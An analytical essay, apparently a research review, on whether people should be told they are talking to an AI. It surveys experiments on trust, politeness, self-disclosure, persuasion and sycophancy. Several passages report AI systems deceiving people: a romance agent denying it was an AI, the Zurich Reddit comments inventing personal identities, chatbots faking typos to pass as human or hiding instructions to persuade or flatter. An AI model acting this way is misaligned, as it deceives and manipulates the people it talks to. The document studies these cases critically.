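Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues collected their data between December 2017 and January 2018, using a bot that exchanged moves but no words. The sales bots of 2019 followed a script, and the words "I am an AI" still suggested an automated telephone menu. Dvorak and colleagues used ChatGPT in January 2023, two months after its release, when fewer than half of their participants had tried it.

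The evidence is split on whether the penalty shrinks as people get used to good AI. Customers who had used AI before reacted less badly to the sales bot, but having used ChatGPT did not significantly reduce the losses in Dvorak and colleagues' games. The drop in the prisoner's dilemma was also roughly similar in 2018 and 2023, at ten points and seven, which suggests that people are not reluctant only because the machines are clumsy. The 80% fall in sales is much harder to apply to the present, because it comes from one company, one type of call and a bot that nobody would deploy today.

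### Before, during or after

Luo and colleagues also varied when customers found out in the sales experiment, and report that late disclosure reduced the loss of sales. A seller who must disclose therefore has a reason to wait as long as possible, until the customer has formed a view of the caller or has already decided. By then, the notice is nearly useless to a customer who would have wanted to take more care. The European rule prevents this delay by requiring disclosure no later than the first interaction.

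There is a case for telling customers at the end, as the seller prefers. A customer told then has already judged the advice on its merits, and if she can still cancel, she can reconsider knowing that it came from a machine. An early notice may stop her from hearing good advice, and the cooperation games suggest that later experience does not easily correct the first impression. But late disclosure only works if the decision is reversible. The volunteers in the romance study learned the truth after seven days, when they had already confided in the AI and some had installed its app.

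A disclosure in the middle of a conversation would have helped most when a volunteer became suspicious and asked whether the agent was an AI, but the agent lied. Gressel and colleagues later put five plain questions like "Are you an AI?" to three commercial models running the same persona, 20 times each, and never got an admission. The duty to answer such questions truthfully matters here as much as the opening notice, because it applies when the person wants to know.

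### A claim not to be deceived

The arguments so far have been about using a notice to improve trust. Another argument for a notice needs only the first premise and the moral claim that people are entitled not to be deceived about whom they are dealing with. The idea is at least as old as Kant. If you deceive someone about what you are doing, she cannot agree to it or refuse, because she does not know what it is. Even if she benefits, you have made the decision for her.

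A company can deceive people without lying. If it knows that callers will assume a person is speaking, and benefits from that assumption, its silence has the same effect as a false statement. Silence isn't deceptive when nobody would make that assumption. The argument therefore supports state laws that require a notice when a reasonable person would be fooled. It gives little support to New York's reminders for adults who knowingly opened a companion app, which need a different justification.

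Suppose a debt charity runs a telephone line on which an AI called Emma gives better advice than any of its staff. A caller follows the advice and clears her debts. She also tells Emma about her husband's gambling, which she has told no one else, because she believes that another woman is listening and understands. When she learns the truth, she has a complaint, even though the budget plan was good. The argument from trust can't explain that complaint, since she relied on a reliable system and a notice might have made her hang up.

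Someone who calls only to ask when a court form is due seems to have little to complain about if she isn't told that a machine answered. Her complaint seems to get stronger the more she gives that she would have given only to a human, such as a secret or a promise.

Most people would want to know if a friend had been paid to like them, even if they would otherwise never find out. By the same reasoning, a caller who never learns that they spoke to a machine may still have lost something. Excusing secrecy whenever the advice is excellent would also be impractical, because operators would judge their own advice, and those with bad bots are often as confident as those with good ones.

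### The Zurich experiment

In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it, revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had been posting AI-written comments there for months without telling anyone. In some comments the AI posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. Before some replies, another model guessed the poster's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts. A draft of the results reported that the AI changed people's minds several times as often as human commenters did. The researchers argued that the test would be realistic only if people did not know about it. After an outcry they decided not to publish the results.

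Secrecy may be defensible for comments that contained only an argument, because members had asked for someone to change their minds and a good argument is equally good whoever writes it. That defence does not extend to comments that invented personal experiences. "I went through this myself, and I disagree with you" gives a reader a reason only if it is true, and it is never true when an AI writes it. A human research assistant who made up the same story would have done the same wrong, so part of what was bad about the experiment had nothing to do with AI. Telling readers that the writer was an AI would still have prevented it, because no reader would have taken the story for testimony.

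The comments that only made arguments are harder to judge. Here the members' complaint rests less on what any single comment did to them than on the forum's rules, which did not allow undisclosed AI. The members had agreed on how they wanted to talk to each other, and the researchers overrode that agreement. The romance study also deceived people, but its volunteers had agreed to take part in a study and knew they could leave.

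### When the notice costs users something

The main objection to a right to know comes from the cooperation games. Players who cooperated more also earned more, so the label probably cost people money. If a notice leads someone to ignore good advice or wait an hour for a human, it arguably protects her dignity but leaves her worse off. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues take this objection seriously. They hold that the people affected must decide whether to be told, since anything else would violate their autonomy and dignity. But they point out that nobody can decide case by case, because a machine cannot ask your permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a machine. People would have to agree on a general policy in advance, much as orchestras agreed to hold auditions behind a screen.

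The comparison with orchestras supports less secrecy than it seems to, because jurors at a blind audition know about the screen and nobody tells them anything false about the player. A service could do the same by announcing, "Either a person or an AI will answer you." Participants in Dvorak and colleagues' games who knew only that much showed no loss of trust or cooperation. This result is promising, but ChatGPT was playing on behalf of a real person, which gave participants a reason to treat it like one. Such an announcement would probably not satisfy the Commission, which rejects general statements that a website uses AI. It would also not help people calibrate their trust, since those who ignore the possibility of a machine can hardly adjust to it.

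The size of the loss from disclosure also matters, as does who bears it. On the sales calls, the measured loss was the company's. In the games it was the players', but it came to a few percentage points of cooperation for small sums. Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist of technology at Oxford, told Nature Asia that he hoped for a right to know in most situations, or at least wherever the exchange could cause material or psychological harm. That minimum seems right for debt advice, dating and medical questions. The case for a notice is weaker for a call to book a table, though giving one is also very little trouble for the caller.

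## Why people respond socially to machines they know are machines

Some people thank a chatbot, feel rude when they close its window, or tell it things they have told nobody else, even though they know it is software. These are social responses, meaning that people apply to a machine the habits they use with each other. Because these users already know they are talking to software, whether an identity notice can affect them depends on why they respond this way.

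### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published the chatbot ELIZA in 1966. *How Do Fans Use AI Social Chatbots?* explains that programs of this generation answered simple remarks by applying rules of syntax and substitution. ELIZA looked for a keyword in each sentence, split the sentence around it, changed "my" to "your" and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. If a user typed "I am worried about my exams", it could return "How long have you been worried about your exams?", though it had no information about what an exam is. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, who can plausibly answer almost anything with a question.

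In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and so must have known it was a program. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested recording sessions, people accused him of wanting to spy on their most intimate thoughts. He concluded that a short time with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

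Neither story is good evidence of delusion. Someone writing in her diary would also want her employer to leave the room, and nobody would infer that she thinks the diary sympathises with her. The secretary may have felt that ELIZA understood her, but she may also have been playing along or using it as a private place to sort out her thoughts.

### The politeness experiment

When a waiter asks how your meal was, you will probably give a kinder answer than you would give a friend who asks the next day. Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford, and his colleagues used this habit to find out whether people are polite to computers. Nass, Steuer and Tauber presented the idea that "computers are social actors" in 1994. *Are people polite to computers?* reports two experiments with 30 people each, the first with computers that used only text. The procedure is known in detail from Heyselaar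 (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, who later repeated it:

1. The computer showed each student 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. It supposedly chose them from 1,000 facts to suit what the student already knew, but everyone got the same 20.
2. It set a multiple-choice test of 12 questions. Students thought these had correct answers, but they did not.
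3. It told every student that the same eight answers were right, and praised its own teaching as it went through them.
4. The student then rated the computer's performance on that same computer, on an identical one in another room, or on paper.

The praise made the polite answer obvious. Otherwise, the researchers gave the program as few social cues as they could. It had no face or voice, called itself "this computer" instead of "I", and never used the student's name.

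Students who gave their ratings on the same computer were more positive (5.6 on the study's index) than those who went to another room (4.5). The same-computer ratings also varied less, which the researchers read as a sign of white lies. The second experiment found the same pattern with computers that spoke.

Nass and his colleagues thought it very unlikely that the students believed the computer had feelings, because the students used computers every day and many wrote their own programs. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) reports that, across this line of research, people responded socially to computers even when they explicitly denied that computers deserved it. Concern for the programmer's feelings would not explain the result either, since a programmer could read the answers just as easily from the computer next door.

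In a 2000 review of the research, Nass and Moon proposed that people respond socially to computers mindlessly. A few social cues set off a script, a learned routine like the one for ordering a drink in a bar, and people follow it without asking whether it suits the situation. Nass and Moon concluded that neither deliberate social behaviour nor anthropomorphism, by which they meant a conscious belief that the machine has human qualities, could explain these responses. *Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) lists more examples from the same research group. People rated a computer more highly if they were on a team with it, and preferred one that flattered them. They also thought that a machine with a female voice knew more about love and one with a male voice more about computers.

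This evidence makes it unlikely that the students mistook a computer for a person. It does less to rule out vaguer beliefs that people might be embarrassed to admit, such as that the machine would somehow mind. The experiment suggests that people are polite to computers, but because no group rated a human tutor, it doesn't show whether they are as polite as they would be to a person.

### Thirty years later

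Heyselaar ran what she describes as the first direct replication of the politeness study, with 132 participants at a Dutch university. She followed the original scripts but left out the paper questionnaire. Both groups rated the computer 5.7 on average. The effect size was −0.03, compared with roughly 1.6 in the original, estimated from its reported test statistic.

The original study had only ten people in each group, so a difference had to reach about *d* = 0.9 to be statistically significant. If people in the 1990s were only slightly polite to computers, a significant result from a study that small would have greatly exaggerated the effect. Heyselaar's data rule out anything close to the original result but are compatible with a politeness effect of up to about 0.3.

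Heyselaar thinks people's social response to desktop computers has faded because the machines are no longer new, and expects the response to chatbots to fade too, perhaps within a generation. She points to a study in which people talked to a chatbot for three weeks and found it less likeable and less believable with each conversation.

Her experiment can't establish that the effect has faded, because the original study may have overstated it. She acknowledges that participants may also have been polite in both rooms because they assumed that all computers are now connected. Consistent with this, both of her groups gave about the same rating as the polite group in the original, although Dutch students in 2022 and Stanford students three decades earlier may use rating scales differently. People may also need stronger social cues now than they did then. A computer that praised its own teaching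 was unusually sociable in the early 1990s, but today's chatbots can discuss subjects as personal as a user's divorce.

Gambino and colleagues had already suggested a different revision. They argue that people with years of experience of voice assistants and automated helpers have developed scripts for dealing with machines, and may follow these as mindlessly as they follow scripts for people. On this account, a man who barks "Stop!" at a smart speaker is following such a script without thinking about what a speaker is. If they are right, knowing that something is a machine matters, because it helps determine whether people follow their script for machines or their script for people. The cooperation games, in which the bot label alone made players less cooperative, fit this account fairly well.

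No one appears to have published a repeat of the politeness experiment with a language model. The older results may not carry over. *The User-In-Context Framework* points out that they typically came from single sessions with computers that followed fixed rules, while current chatbots adapt to their users and remember them.

A modern version would also be harder to interpret. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites research in which rude prompts made language models perform worse, so a user who types "please" may only be trying to get better answers. Someone who gives a chatbot a generous rating in the chat itself may expect it to remember. There is better evidence that a machine's politeness affects people. *Talking Past the Machine* notes that people judge polite systems to be more trustworthy, even though the courtesy has no feeling behind it.

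### Telling secrets to a machine

Confiding in a machine is riskier than being polite to it, and knowing that it is a machine can make people more open. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment with an animated interviewer that screened people for mental health problems. It asked where they were from, then about their sleep and other symptoms, and finally what they were most proud of. It nodded, smiled and expressed sympathy. The researchers told some participants that it was fully automatic and others that a person in another room controlled it. Regardless of what participants were told, a hidden human operated it in some sessions.

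Among the 154 people analyzed, those who thought they were talking to a computer were less afraid that the interviewer would think badly of them (16.5 against 18.6 on the questionnaire) and tried less hard to make a good impression (56.3 against 59.8). Both effects are modest. The paper reports an effect size of 0.75 for the first, but its test statistic implies about 0.4. Whether a human was actually operating the interviewer made no detectable difference to either score.

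The experiment does not cleanly compare a human with a machine, because participants who heard about the puppet also heard that a colleague would be watching and listening to them. One said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." Participants may therefore have been reacting to an audience, and might have been just as open with a human they expected never to meet again. Gratch and colleagues also measured how comfortable people felt, not how much they revealed.

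People's fear of judgement depended on whether they believed a human was involved, even when they were wrong. Some of those who thought they were talking only to a program had a human operator on the other end, and this did not make them more guarded. An accurate notice such as "You are talking to an AI" could encourage a similar mistake, because users may well take it to mean that nobody will read the conversation, although employees may read it later. Companies can also design systems to encourage this kind of openness. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025) discusses adjusting a conversational system's social cues so that people feel less judged and disclose more, which could help a patient describe her symptoms or help a business collect data.

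People can also feel better after confiding in something they believe is a machine. Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* describes an experiment that Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner published in 2018. Participants chatted online about either a personal worry or their schedule for the day. *Replika in the Metaverse* puts the number of participants at 98. Their partner was always a person, but the researchers told some of them that it was a chatbot and others that it was a person.

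Participants who had talked about their feelings came away more optimistic and felt better understood than those who had talked about their schedules. The benefit was the same whether they thought their partner was a chatbot or a human, and so was the amount they disclosed.

Ho, Hancock and Miner divided 98 people among four groups, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference. They used human partners because no chatbot in 2018 could respond well enough. The experiment is therefore a good test of the label, though a poor one of the chatbots available then. Its result is more relevant today because current models can respond to a personal worry far better.

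A later experiment found a disadvantage for machines. Meng and Dai (2021), in *Emotional Support from AI Chatbots*, asked people to discuss something stressful with a chatbot or a human. Offering emotional support made both seem more supportive, but the effect was larger for the human. A chatbot that disclosed things about itself without offering support reduced stress less than one that did not respond to the person's stress at all. Presumably people take little comfort in a chatbot's account of its own troubles because they know it hasn't had any.

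### A research assistant called Sam

An identity notice might also have less effect than the way a company introduces its chatbot. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, describes an experiment by Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues (*Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*). Twenty-two adults each talked to two identical chatbots about their health, work, social life and goals. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as "Sam", a human research assistant.

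People wrote more to Sam than to D12, found the conversation more comforting, and rated Sam more capable of feeling and acting. Yet most of them suspected that both were chatbots. Laban concludes that the introduction itself made the difference, and that people did not have to believe it. But participants found D12 slightly friendlier and used more emotional language with it, and they did not trust either significantly more.

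This result is interesting but fragile. The sample was small, and participants who suspected that Sam was a chatbot were not certain. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance of a human reader may well write a little more just in case. Both chatbots followed the same script, so some participants may have become suspicious only when the second one repeated the first one's questions. A stronger test would tell everyone that they were talking to an AI and vary only its name and manner.

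The study also seems to contradict Gratch and colleagues, who found people more at ease when they believed no human was involved. The difference may be due to what people had to talk about. Gratch and colleagues cite a review that found people admit more to computers than in traditional interviews and questionnaires, especially about things that are illegal, unethical or stigmatised. A human listener may encourage people to say more about their jobs and goals but make them hide their drinking. Research on robots is also mixed. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* describes one study in which people shared more with a human than with a humanoid robot, and another in which they felt less tense with a robot than with a human.

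So a notice may make some people less forthcoming and others more so, depending on whether they wanted company or feared judgement.

### Four explanations

Someone might treat a machine as a social partner for at least four reasons: a false belief, an automatic habit, make-believe, or a considered judgement that the machine is useful or kind. These can be hard for an observer to tell apart, but an identity notice would affect them very differently.

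The volunteers in the romance-baiting study mistakenly believed they were texting a person. Of the four reasons, this is the only one that simply telling people they are talking to an AI corrects. It explains why a notice can have such large effects on sales calls, where customers did not know they were talking to a bot.

People can also believe a machine is conscious while knowing it is a machine. In 2022, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. His job included testing the model, so a notice that it was an AI would have told him nothing new. Reinecke's *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist* mentions the case along with a study in which 67% of participants attributed at least some conscious experience to ChatGPT. Disputing these beliefs requires discussing what such systems are like inside, which the notice "You are talking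 to an AI" does not address.

Nass and Moon favoured the second explanation, automatic habit. Reinecke supports a version of it with an experiment by Heider and Simmel, who showed people a short film of moving geometric shapes. All but one viewer described the shapes as characters that chased, fought or tried to escape. Reinecke argues that language is an even stronger signal of a mind, because until recently only beings with minds used it. Infants who cannot yet talk treat communication as a sign that something is an agent. In *All Too Human?*, Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024) also describe such perceptions as largely involuntary, and report that lonely people are more prone to them.

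Such habits resemble optical illusions, in which two lines still look unequal after we measure them and find that they are the same length. Similarly, a notice probably cannot stop a user from feeling a twinge of guilt when she ignores a chatbot's advice, but it might help her disregard the feeling when she makes a decision. If Gambino and colleagues are right, a notice could do more, by prompting the habits she has learned for machines before the ones for people take over. This would work best at the start, because a chatbot that then converses exactly like a friend would keep prompting her habits for people. Lombard and Xu, in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, think that mindless and mindful processes both contribute. If so, knowing that a chatbot is a machine should weaken social responses without abolishing them, which is roughly what happened in the cooperation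 games.

Much conversation with chatbots is probably a kind of make-believe. The philosopher Kendall Walton described a man who grips his chair during a horror film about a green slime but does not run out of the cinema or call the police. His emotion is vivid, but he feels it as part of a game, knowing there is no slime. Similarly, a user who asks a chatbot to play a detective and then flirts with the detective can do so without mistaking the chatbot for a person.

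Someone who plays a game with a chatbot character accepted that it was a machine when she began, so an identity notice gives her no new information and may briefly spoil the mood. A notice could be useful when she asks about something outside the game, for instance when she asks the detective character whether she can take two medicines together. The viewer in Walton's example stays in his seat because nothing in the film can harm him, but a chatbot's reply can lead her to take the wrong dose. She would need to know that the character's medical advice is part of the story, and a notice that she is talking to an AI doesn't include that information.

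The remaining explanation is that users have a reason to respond socially. A chatbot is available at any hour, doesn't get bored, and won't gossip about them. One participant in Gratch and colleagues' experiment said, "A human being would be judgmental." *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a standard theory of intimacy, in which people feel close to a partner whose responses make them feel understood, validated and cared for. Users can observe for themselves whether a chatbot's replies are attentive and gentle, and a user who calls a chatbot "kind" may be right if she means only that.

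A user goes beyond responding socially if she concludes that the chatbot cares what happens to her, or that its gentle replies must also be accurate. The first conclusion is a belief about what the system is like inside and the second is a mistake about its reliability, and a notice that she is talking to an AI doesn't change either one.

If a user chose to talk to a machine because it is a machine, a notice saying that it is one would only confirm her reason. Other facts might change her behaviour, and seeing which ones do is a way to tell whether she is acting on judgement or habit. If she confides in it because she expects privacy, telling her that the company stores every conversation and lets some of its staff read them should make her more careful.

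## What an AI notice does in a live conversation

Reasoning about habits and make-believe can't establish whether a notice has any effect when it repeats what users already know. Two teams tested this directly in the summer of 2026, one with a chatbot that argued for political policies and the other with a chatbot that flattered people about their quarrels. Neither team found that an identity notice made a difference, though one result is much firmer than the other.

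### A campaign chatbot with and without a label

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) recruited 1,500 UK adults in the last week of July, just before the European rule began to apply. Each participant rated their support for one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, and then rated the policy again. The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade participants with facts and evidence without revealing this goal. All participants knew that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

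| Group | What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|---|
| No label (509 people) | An ordinary chat window | 12.6 points |
| AI label (494) | A card before the chat and a banner during it, both saying that this was an AI chatbot | 13.1 points |
| AI label and intent notice (497) | The same card, plus the position the chatbot would argue for, its instructions and its method; the banner also said it was instructed to change their opinion | 6.3 points |

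The label opened with the words "AI-generated content" and carried a badge that the European Commission provides for marking such content. The card then said that the other party was "an AI chatbot, not a person", and the banner repeated this throughout the conversation. The explicit statement was needed because a human can paste AI-generated text into a chat, so the opening words and badge alone would not have made clear that the other party was an AI. The notice was probably at least as prominent as any a real company would use. Participants had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds, and 97.8% of those who saw only the AI label remembered it afterwards.

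The researchers also kept the chatbot from learning which group a participant was in, so it could not argue harder against people who had seen a notice. The human advisers in the coin-jar experiment did argue harder when they had to disclose a conflict of interest.

The raw averages for the groups with and without the AI label differ by half a point, in the opposite direction from what we would expect if the label protected people. After adjusting for each person's starting view and the policy they discussed, the difference is 0.06 points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had decided in advance to treat any difference smaller than 3.7 points as negligible. This limit corresponds to *d* = 0.15, because attitudes in their pilot had a standard deviation of 24.5 points.

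The equivalence test ruled out an effect of 3.7 points or more in either direction (*p* = 0.002). The estimate is about three standard errors from each limit (SE = 1.23 points), and its 90% confidence interval, from −1.97 to 2.08, is well inside the limits.

The limit of 3.7 points on a 100-point scale is 29% of the 12.6 points by which the chatbot moved people who saw no label. With enough participants, a label that removed a quarter of the chatbot's influence could have passed as making no difference. The data are more precise than the test required, though. At the lower end of the interval, the label removes about two points, or roughly a sixth of the influence. A benefit that small remains possible, but anything much larger is unlikely.

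When the researchers asked people who they had been talking to, 98% of those who saw no label said an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of that group remembered seeing an AI label, although they had not been shown one. So hardly anyone learned anything new from the label. The experiment is strong evidence about users who already know they are talking to an AI, but it provides little evidence about those who don't.

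The study also tests trust only indirectly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked how warmly people felt towards the chatbot and whether it had tried to manipulate them, and the label changed neither answer by more than the limits they had set. These questions come closer to measuring trust in the chatbot's intentions than trust in its competence.

The intent notice had a much larger effect, reducing the shift in attitudes by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone. The effect size is only 0.25, but the reduction is about half of the total shift the chatbot produced. The estimated effect went in the same direction for all 60 policies, although this is slightly weaker evidence of consistency than it seems because the statistical model pulls each policy's estimate towards the average.

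People who saw the intent notice still paid attention to the conversation. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label, and 15.5% of them explicitly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, compared with 7.1% of the group without a label. They also reported more persuasion knowledge, which is the awareness that someone is trying to persuade you, and how. They found the conversation more manipulative and thought worse of the campaign behind it, but they were not significantly angrier.

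The intent notice revealed several things at once, including that the chatbot had instructions to hide its goal, so the experiment can't show which of them people reacted to. People who saw the notice still moved 6.3 points towards a position they knew the chatbot had instructions to promote.

### A chatbot that takes the user's side

Many people are more likely to meet a chatbot that agrees with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy, than a fairly obvious persuader such as a campaign bot. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, such as a time when they had excluded someone or made someone uncomfortable. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and morally acceptable.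 Each conversation lasted eight turns.

The researchers divided participants among four versions of the chat window. The first had no banner. The second had an identity notice, "This chatbot is AI, not human." The third had a banner that identified the chatbot as AI and warned, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth added that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

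Afterwards, participants rated their moral trust in the chatbot (roughly, whether it is honest and well-intentioned) and their performance trust (whether it is reliable and capable). They also rated whether they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise, make amends or change. In earlier experiments, a flattering chatbot made people less willing to repair a conflict, so an effective warning should make them more willing to do so and less sure that they were right.

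The identity notice did not detectably change either kind of trust, or how objective, helpful or understanding people found the chatbot. Every effect was smaller than *d* = 0.08, but with about 650 people per group, these results don't rule out a true effect somewhat under 0.2. The warnings about flattery lowered trust slightly.

For influence, Ibrahim and colleagues fixed a rule in advance. They would conclude that a banner had no meaningful effect only if its 95% confidence interval ruled out an improvement of *d* = 0.15 or more. In the table, a positive number in the last two columns is an improvement:

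| Banner | Moral trust | Performance trust | Less sure of being right (95% interval) | More willing to repair (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, not human | No detectable change | No detectable change | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| May flatter you | −0.18 | −0.11 | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.19) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| May flatter you, and this does harm | −0.16 | −0.11 | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

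All six intervals include zero, so no banner demonstrably helped. But only the intervals for how the identity notice and the most severe warning affected willingness to repair clearly meet the rule for having no meaningful effect. The interval for the identity notice's effect on people's belief that they were right ends exactly at the limit after rounding. In the other three comparisons, all involving warnings about flattery, the benefit could be slightly above the limit. The data support the claim that any benefit is probably small, which is weaker than the claim in the paper's title that warnings do not shift the chatbot's influence.

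The contrast between trust and influence is also less sharp than it first appears. The warnings lowered performance trust by 0.11, which was statistically significant, and people's confidence in being right by 0.08 or 0.09, which was not. These effects are almost the same size, and the researchers do not report testing the difference between them, so we can't conclude that the warnings changed one more than the other. The contrast is more convincing for moral trust and for the most severe warning's effect on repair, which was practically zero.

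This experiment is less precise than the British one, partly because participants rated their conflict only after the chat. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked for opinions before and after, so they could subtract much of the variation between people. Ibrahim and colleagues also had no group that talked to an honest chatbot, so they can't tell how much the flattery influenced participants in this sample, or what share of that influence a reduction of 0.09 would remove.

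### When the label is news

If the notice failed only because people already knew they were talking to an AI, it should work on people who didn't know. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this, although its participants read a message instead of having a conversation. In a 2024 experiment, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written case for one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an "expert AI model" wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about its author.

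Among readers who got no label, only 31% thought an AI had written the message, while 39% thought a human had and the rest were unsure. An AI label would therefore have told most of them something they didn't already believe, and 94.6% of those who received it believed it. Yet the label made no detectable difference to how much the messages persuaded people. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and readers with the AI label differed from those without one by 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Even at the unfavourable end of that interval, the label would remove less than a fifth of the effect. Readers who saw the human label moved about one point more than those who saw the AI label, which could easily be chance.

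The label in that study was more flattering than the one the law requires. "Expert AI model" may have reassured readers about the author's competence while telling them it was a machine. Gallegos and colleagues had also removed factual errors from the messages by hand, so readers had none to catch.

Two experiments with live chatbots support the same conclusion. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) asked people to describe either a conspiracy theory they believed or another belief that most experts reject. The 955 people in the final sample then had a two-round chat with GPT-4o, which tried to talk them out of the belief with evidence. Some expected to chat with an AI, and others with an "expert". The researchers also varied whether the chatbot's tone was neutral or human-like, to test whether sounding like a person made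 it more persuasive.

Confidence fell by about ten points for conspiracy theories and five for the other beliefs, and neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference. A Bayes factor, which compares how well two statistical models predict the data, favoured the simpler model without label or tone by more than 500,000 to one. Because the more complicated model contained six extra terms, this ratio does not show how firmly the data rule out a small effect of the label alone.

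Not everyone who was told they were talking to an expert believed it. In their comments at the end, 45% of that group clearly referred to a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Boissin and colleagues found no difference after excluding those who had detected the AI. More people dropped out of the expert group than the AI group (47.5% against 42.7%), but the result also held when the researchers assumed that none of the dropouts had changed their minds.

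*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest live comparison. Its first study had 5,198 participants, some of whom talked to a chatbot about whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that state residents pay. The chatbot introduced itself either as an AI or as another human participant. Talking to it raised support for the policy by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, compared with watching an unrelated video. The difference in support between the AI and human introductions was 0.00 points (standard error 0.033).

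Chen and colleagues also surveyed participants five weeks later, which few researchers in this field do. The chatbot's effect had shrunk to 0.21 points, and it was 0.018 points larger for the version that claimed to be human. Fewer people answered the second survey, so the estimate of this difference is less precise. An honest introduction could have reduced the lasting effect by almost half without the study detecting it.

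### Experiments in which identity mattered

One recent experiment, reported in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), contradicts these results. It followed almost the same procedure as Boissin and colleagues, but with people who disliked the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. They debated the theory for three rounds with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Some knew they were talking to an AI, while others thought it was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. To keep up the pretence, the chatbot delayed its replies and made occasional spelling mistakes.

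People who knew they were talking to an AI lost about seven points of confidence in their theory, while those who thought they were talking to a human lost about 13. Those who knew also found the AI less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom to decide for themselves. Ballot and colleagues had predicted that people who knew would lose more confidence, because they expected people to feel less threatened by a machine.

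The gap is probably smaller than six points. The researchers removed 87 people from the human-label group for doubting that their partner was human, which left about 185. People who find a partner unconvincing may be more likely to suspect a bot, and such people all stayed in the AI-label group. Including the 87 would cut the gap to about four points if they had changed their minds as much as the AI-label group did, and to under two if they had not changed their minds at all.

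Ballot and colleagues suggest that source matters more for health because the topic is personal, and that people have become warier of chatbots since the earlier study. Both explanations are plausible, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show which is right.

*Artificial Influence?* reports another partial exception. In its experiment, 1,690 Americans with a false or unsupported belief talked to ChatGPT, but some thought they were talking to an expert or a fellow survey respondent. The supposed expert was more persuasive than the supposed respondent. ChatGPT under its own name had no significant advantage over the supposed respondent, but it was not less persuasive either. This suggests that a chatbot gains more from seeming expert than from seeming human, and an identity notice would remove both advantages.

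Labels on pictures have a clearer effect. *Labeling AI-generated media online* describes two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images in social media posts reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A picture of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if someone photographed it there, so readers who learn that an AI made it can no longer treat it as evidence. But readers can still consider the reasons in an argument for paying student athletes after learning that an AI wrote it.

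### Trust and influence can change separately

Ibrahim and colleagues found a small loss of trust without a reliable loss of influence. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, found the same pattern with a misleading article arguing that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. A passage explaining why AI makes errors and repeats human biases lowered people's trust in AI-generated information, but did not significantly reduce how much they relied on the article when answering questions about the economy. A one-line disclaimer that ChatGPT "can make mistakes" changed neither their trust nor their reliance on the article. In a second experiment, correcting the article's claims did reduce its influence.

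A warning can also reduce an AI's influence without detectably lowering trust. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned people that language models can have motives beyond accuracy and that someone can prompt them to persuade. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in political views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Trust in generative AI fell by only 0.83 points out of 100, which could be due to chance.

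The 48% is a rougher figure than its interval suggests. The chatbot nearly always argued against a participant's starting view, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, even if nothing has persuaded them. Orchinik and Rand therefore caution that the total change is not a clean measure of persuasion. The comparison between people who did and did not see the warning is sound, and the warning reduced the change by about two points on a 100-point scale. Their trust question was about AI in general, so participants could decide that this particular chatbot had an agenda without changing their answer.

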